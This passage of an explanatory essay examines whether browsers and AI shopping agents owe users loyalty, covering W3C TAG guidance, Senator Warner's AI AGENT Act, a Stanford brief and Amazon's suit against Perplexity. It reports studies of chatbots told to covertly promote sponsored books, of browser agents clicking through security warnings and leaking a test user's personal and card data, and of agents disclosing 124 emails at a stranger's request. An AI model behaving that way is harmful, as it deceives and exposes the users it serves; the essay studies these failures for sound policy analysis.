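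The October note removed both conditions. The TAG now holds that collecting payment does not compromise loyalty, even if the user accepted the arrangement passively, as with a pre-installed default. The user agent still owes its loyalty to the user, not whoever pays. A browser maker could accept Google's money if it believed Google's search engine was best for its users, but not if it knew a competitor would serve them better. Berjon thinks having Google as the default search engine makes Apple's products worse for most people. If Apple agreed with him, the deal would be disloyal even under the new wording.

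The October wording is more realistic about how browsers earn money, but it is weaker than fiduciary law. A lawyer who receives money from the other side must disclose it and get the client's consent. The TAG's duty of honesty requires user agents to communicate trade-offs clearly. Those trade-offs could include search payments, but the note does not explicitly require implementers to disclose who pays them or how much.

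### Objections within the W3C

Some participants opposed *Privacy Principles* because they believed it would harm advertising or give browsers too much power. A *Formal Objection (Proposed Statement review)* from September 2024 argued that the text was too broad, ignored how websites pay for their content and strayed into regulation. The Movement for an Open Web (MOW, 2022) had earlier devoted part of its response to what it saw as a change to the user agent's purpose.

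Lafon (2024), reporting for the W3C, describes one dispute over whether billing advertisers is "ancillary" to what a visitor wants from a site. The objector called the term misleading because advertisers fund the content people consume. The task force accepted some of the objector's points and rejected others. The final text still calls billing ancillary, stating that advertising income helps keep a site available but that the site's owners receive most of the benefit. According to a May 2025 message on the W3C's mailing list, the objection ended in consensus.

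The *Formal Objection on Privacy Principles (Technical Report)* was about parents' role in protecting children online. Internet providers can offer child-protection settings to the person who pays the bill, often a parent. The objector feared that moving these settings into the browser would shift responsibility from parents to browser makers, and called this "an attempt to increase the power of the browser".

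Loyalty to the user limits what parents and employers can do. W3C asks user agents to balance well-meaning parents' need to protect their children with children's need for protection from malicious parents. A browser on an employer's computer should report an employee's behaviour only when necessary to enforce reasonable limits, and the employee must know about it. These rules protect people who cannot easily use another device. But the objector was right that the rules give browser makers power, because in practice the makers decide how to balance the competing interests.

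### How the duties are enforced

The duties have the most influence before a feature reaches the public, when W3C reviewers use *Privacy Principles* to assess new standards. Specification writers are supposed to consult it early so that their features pass review. The W3C cannot fine a browser maker for disloyalty, and users cannot sue under either document.

This process depends on agreement, which the duties do not always produce. The task force could not agree on how browsers should treat features that give sites information they can already get in other ways, such as how quickly a page responds to a click. Both sides could claim to be protecting users. Supporters argued that these features are efficient and hard to use for extracting personal data. Opponents expected more sites to collect the information if doing so became easier, and wanted users to be able to turn the features off.

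Once a browser is on the market, competition and publicity become the checks on its behaviour. In an early draft of the note, W3C's TAG made the same point as Nottingham about switching, and added that security researchers help people choose by exposing hostile behaviour. It also said browser developers have a culture of serving users, but warned that browsers that abandon this culture must lose customers fast enough to keep the problem from spreading. The published versions omit this argument.

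Third-party cookies, which let advertisers recognise people across sites, show how weak these pressures can be. W3C's *Web Architecture* blog reports that the TAG has concluded they must be removed from the web. Google nevertheless announced in April 2025 that Chrome would continue to support them. A browser that sends such cookies between unrelated sites fails its duty of protection, according to an example in the note, but Google could make this decision without penalty from the W3C.

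In Pluralistic, Doctorow uses Berjon's paper to argue that the pressure is weaker still for phone apps. Besides the law against reverse-engineering, manufacturers and their business partners can use copyright, patents and contracts against anyone who offers a tool to modify a locked-down device. He also fears that browsers will become more like apps. He reports that in 2023 Google considered a feature that would have let websites turn away people they suspected of using an ad blocker. Google justified it as giving browsers the same abilities as apps.

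Doctorow relies on two freedoms, leaving and modifying, and the TAG's note helps only with leaving. It forbids user agents from trapping people's bookmarks, history, passwords or passkeys, but gives people no right to modify an app.

Regulators could still use the duties. W3C's *Group Note Draft* announcement lists regulators, policymakers and browser developers among the intended readers. A regulator could cite the note as evidence of what users should expect from a browser, but would need a separate law to punish a company that fell short.

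## Whether AI agents can owe the same duties

In its October 2026 note, W3C's TAG counts generative AI systems as user agents if they summarise web pages, help people navigate sites or act on sites for them. Under this guidance, an AI agent that shops or books online owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty, as a browser does. The TAG also says that when a user agent changes content or acts in ways the user cannot easily observe, it should show which sources it relied on, what it did and what happened as a result. This disclosure matters more for AI than for browsers.

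### A choice between two kettles

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle. The agent finds one for $30 that suits the user and another for $45 that is no better for them, but the seller of the $45 kettle pays the agent's provider a commission. Loyalty requires the agent to buy the $30 kettle. The agent cannot count the commission in favour of the $45 kettle, because the commission benefits the provider and the user would pay $15 more.

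Honesty is about what the agent tells the user, including what it bought, where it looked and whether the seller paid its provider. An agent that bought the $45 kettle would be disloyal even if it honestly reported the commission. An agent that bought the $30 kettle would be loyal, but it would be dishonest if it had checked only one shop and implied that it had checked them all.

Accepting a commission is not disloyal in itself. If the user needed a larger kettle and only the $45 one was big enough, a loyal agent could buy it and the provider could keep the commission. But the user may have no way to find out why the agent chose it.

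Telling users about commissions would help, but disclosure is not enough, according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Someone who never sees the $30 kettle cannot tell how much the commission cost them.

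An experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, supports this argument. They randomly marked a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from it.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranking sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
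| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to how often persuasion worked. When the chatbot hid its intent, it persuaded fewer users, but users also found it harder to identify the promoted books.

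Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to promote these books, so their results show how effective a disloyal agent could be, but not how common disloyalty is. Participants also made the final choice themselves, whereas an agent that buys without asking would give users no chance to refuse the purchase.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, but not when the products were harmful. Even where the request works, a loyal agent should protect users without their having to know what to ask.

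### What differs from a browser

Someone buying a kettle through a browser picks the shop, compares the kettles and clicks the button to buy. With an AI agent, they state a goal and the agent decides how to reach it. This makes delegation, one of Marks's three conditions for a fiduciary relationship, much clearer than it is for a browser. Another condition, a defined purpose, is harder to identify. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose limiting the duty to the task the user delegated. The agent's purpose is then to buy a kettle, even if the same agent can also file tax returns.

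The user also sees less when an agent does the browsing. According to *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025), the agent's software describes the current page to an AI model, the model replies with an action such as clicking a link, and the software carries it out and repeats the process. The agent may answer cookie banners, permission requests and security warnings that a browser would have shown to a person. A browser can be honest by displaying a warning, but that does little good if the agent dismisses it without telling the user.

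Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company may train the model, another run it on its servers, and a third build the shopping agent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that the law of agency assumes one person acting for another, whereas all these companies shape what an AI agent does. If the model's developer had trained it to prefer certain sellers, the company offering the shopping agent might not know.

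Marks would hold the deployer responsible, while Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on both developers and deployers. Their approach suits the kettle case better, because the user cannot tell which company caused the bad choice. It would still need rules for dividing responsibility, or each company could blame the other.

### Whether an agent can also serve websites

In April 2026, six months before the TAG published its note, Nottingham argued in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* that AI has no well-defined user agent role. Browser makers and websites publicly agree, through standards bodies, on what a browser may do, and the same terms apply to every user. No such agreement covers what an AI agent may do. Its user therefore depends on software that negotiates for them without those checks, and websites cannot tell what the agent will do with their data.

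Nottingham expects agents to do well inside companies, where contracts control them, and to struggle more elsewhere. He doubts that isolating agents in a secure environment would be enough, because they could still keep asking people for intrusive permissions. He wants common limits on the tools an agent can use, so that people know what to expect.

The TAG has since given AI agents duties, but most of Nottingham's complaint still applies because neither the TAG nor the protocols that connect agents to other software, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, set those limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that these protocols create no obligation of loyalty and do not restrict the commercial use of the data agents collect.

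His account of the browser is harder to square with a duty of loyalty. He writes that a browser balances users' interests against those of websites and is "an agent for them too". For example, sites want their pages to display predictably and need some information about how people use them. But in American agency law, as Cheong and colleagues summarise it, an agent may serve more than one party only if all of them give informed consent. A shopping agent that also represented the kettle's seller could hardly look for the lowest price for the buyer.

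In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both. They expect the large platforms to build go-betweens that serve the platforms' own interests, and call for "agent advocates" that act only for their users.

Nottingham's claim is more convincing if agents owe websites fair dealing instead of loyalty. A lawyer must not lie to the other side, even though the other side is not a client. Similarly, a shopping agent could identify itself and avoid overloading a shop's servers, but ignore the shop's profits when it picks a kettle. It makes sense for standards bodies to balance interests when they negotiate general rules, but an agent making a particular purchase should be on the user's side.

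### Thirty vulnerabilities in eight browser agents

Ukani and colleagues tested how well agents protect their users. They took 15 measurements of eight products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Perplexity's Comet and two Anthropic products. They counted only risks that someone using the underlying browser directly would not have faced, to exclude problems the web already had.

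For many tests, the researchers built a small online shoe shop and asked the agent to find the lowest price. One of the linked pages contained a trap, such as an untrustworthy certificate, a cookie banner or a form asking for personal details. They found 30 vulnerabilities, between two and seven in each product.

Six of the eight agents gave no warning about a test page that Google lists as a phishing site. Four accepted all cookies in at least one test, even though the banner made rejecting them just as easy. Browser Use, an open-source agent, displayed a warning about a site's self-signed certificate, but the Claude model controlling it clicked through to finish the task. Doctorow wanted the user to be able to override such warnings, but here the agent overrode the warning on the user's behalf.

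The researchers also invented a user called Sarah and gave the agents her details in an earlier conversation. Two of them, Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's Director, gave her login details, race and sexual orientation to a page that could show the price without them. Director also disclosed her credit card number. A browser that autofilled a form this way would clearly breach the TAG's duty of protection, which covers the data that sites receive.

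These failures look like mistakes, since nothing in the study suggests that the companies profited from them. Ukani and colleagues suspect that developers without browser expertise disabled protections they did not fully understand. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the duties of protection and care than about the duty of loyalty.

Seven of the 30 vulnerabilities consist of sending page contents to a model on a company's servers, which is how most of these products are designed to work. The tests date from autumn 2025. Since then, Perplexity has added the missing phishing warnings to Comet, and Director has replaced its outdated browser. Some agents also protected users better than an ordinary browser. Comet blocked more trackers, and Project Mariner separated third-party cookies by site, which Chrome does not do by default.

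### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Companies can ignore the TAG's duties without penalty. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that would make similar duties binding. He released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. He is its only listed sponsor, and it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It is pending there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill.

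The June draft, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, is about "custodial user agents", meaning software that a person expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform for them. The person must be able to limit and withdraw that authority. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year would have to let these agents shop, post and change settings on the same terms as the people themselves.

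A company offering such an agent would first register with the FTC. The FTC could accept the company's own statement that it complies, but the FTC or an approved certification body would have to evaluate the registration within 180 days. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier could not earn most of its revenue from any single platform or agent provider, but it could still depend on the industry as a whole for its income.

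The duties in Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* closely resemble a fiduciary's. In a summary of the bill, Warner says that agents with access to people's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Under the draft, an agent may not manage a user's purchases in a way that benefits itself at their expense, causes foreseeable harm or goes against their instructions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of a prudent person and keep records that the user can see. It may not use the user's data for advertising.

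An agent that bought the $45 kettle to earn the commission would break these rules even if the user had agreed to it in the terms of service, because the draft does not let users waive the duties. That is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law, which lets an informed client accept a conflict of interest. The FTC would count a separate violation for each affected user when setting fines, so cheating many people out of $15 each could lead to a large fine.

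Davis Wright Tremaine identifies two gaps in the bill. It does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands a request, for example by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. It also assumes that agents will enter platforms through a separate interface and does not address agents that control the user's own browser, so it is unclear how well the bill would cover products such as Comet that work this way.

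### Stanford's narrower proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want Congress to act. They doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty under existing agency law, because users of AI agents do not directly control the companies behind them.

Their proposal would require developers and deployers to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and forbid them from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. Companies would need informed consent to use the data for anything beyond the task, and the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

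This proposal is more permissive about data than Warner's draft, which bans advertising uses even if the user consents. It may also take longer to cover purchases like the kettle, since Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. Starting there is sensible because companies in those sectors already have experience with fiduciary duties, but it would leave out much everyday shopping, where commissions are an obvious temptation.

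They do not think private lawsuits would be enough to enforce the duty. Users rarely see the breach, and each person's loss is usually small. Few people would sue over $15, even if they discovered a cheaper kettle had been available. They therefore also recommend digital identifiers for agents and mandatory reports to the FTC when agents cause harm.

### Whether anyone could check an agent's loyalty

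Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the technology for enforcing Warner's bill exists yet. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she writes that AI systems cannot yet provide reliable records of why they acted. They also have to infer what a user wants from preferences that may conflict, such as price, quality, status and ethics. An agent might choose the $45 kettle because the user once bought an expensive toaster. That could be a simple mistake, but it would be hard to distinguish from favouring a seller.

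Regulators could get around part of this problem by submitting the same request to an agent many times, with and without a commission, and comparing the purchases. These tests could reveal a pattern, even though they would not explain any single choice, and Warner's draft makes providers answerable for patterns of violations. Testing would not resolve Goodman's other concern, that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

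Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that AI agents cannot meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, partly because they cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from someone else's. In one case they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after an urgent request from someone who was not their owner. Liability also cannot deter software, because software has no money or reputation to lose.

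This is a strong argument against treating the software itself as a fiduciary, but a weaker one against Warner's bill and the Stanford proposal, which would hold companies responsible. A company can lose money, and it can decide not to release an agent that gives away its users' email.

Cheong and colleagues' warning about language applies even if such a law passes. The word "agent" suggests someone who represents the user and answers for failures, so people may trust these products more than they should. The TAG, by contrast, writes that the word "is not incidental" and treats it as a commitment to the user. Until that commitment is enforceable, Cheong and colleagues want companies to state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries. This would correct a misunderstanding, but it would not protect anyone who relied on the product anyway.

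Nottingham, Genasci Smith and colleagues, Goodman, and Cheong and colleagues do not cite Berjon. Cheong and colleagues cite Balkin, Richards and Hartzog. Goodman traces the bill's loyalty requirement to Balkin and Zittrain. Senator Mark Warner had also been working on a related idea since 2019, before Berjon's paper. His earlier ACCESS Act would have let people appoint a trusted service to manage their social media settings, as he recalls in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026). These proposals support Berjon's general idea, but they don't show that he influenced them.

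### When a website objects

A loyal agent still has to respect other people's rights. A human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent that ignored safety rules to serve its user could be dangerous. The right course is less clear when a user wants an agent to enter a website and the website's owner does not.

Amazon sued Perplexity over this question in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, contrary to Amazon's terms. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026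 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, the court concluded that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

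The decision helps users who want to choose their own shopping agent, but it does not give agents a general right to enter websites. The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principle about AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. It did not decide whether Perplexity owes its users loyalty. A company can owe loyalty to someone it helps to shop, even if the user is treated as the person who enters the shop.

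Warner's draft would give websites more control over how agents behave but less power to exclude them. An agent could do no more on a platform than its user could, and the platform could set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. A platform that rejected an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to give the FTC its reasons, and the agent's provider could appeal. Amazon, for example, may have sound security reasons for refusing some agents, but it also has a commercial reason because it offers its own shopping agent.
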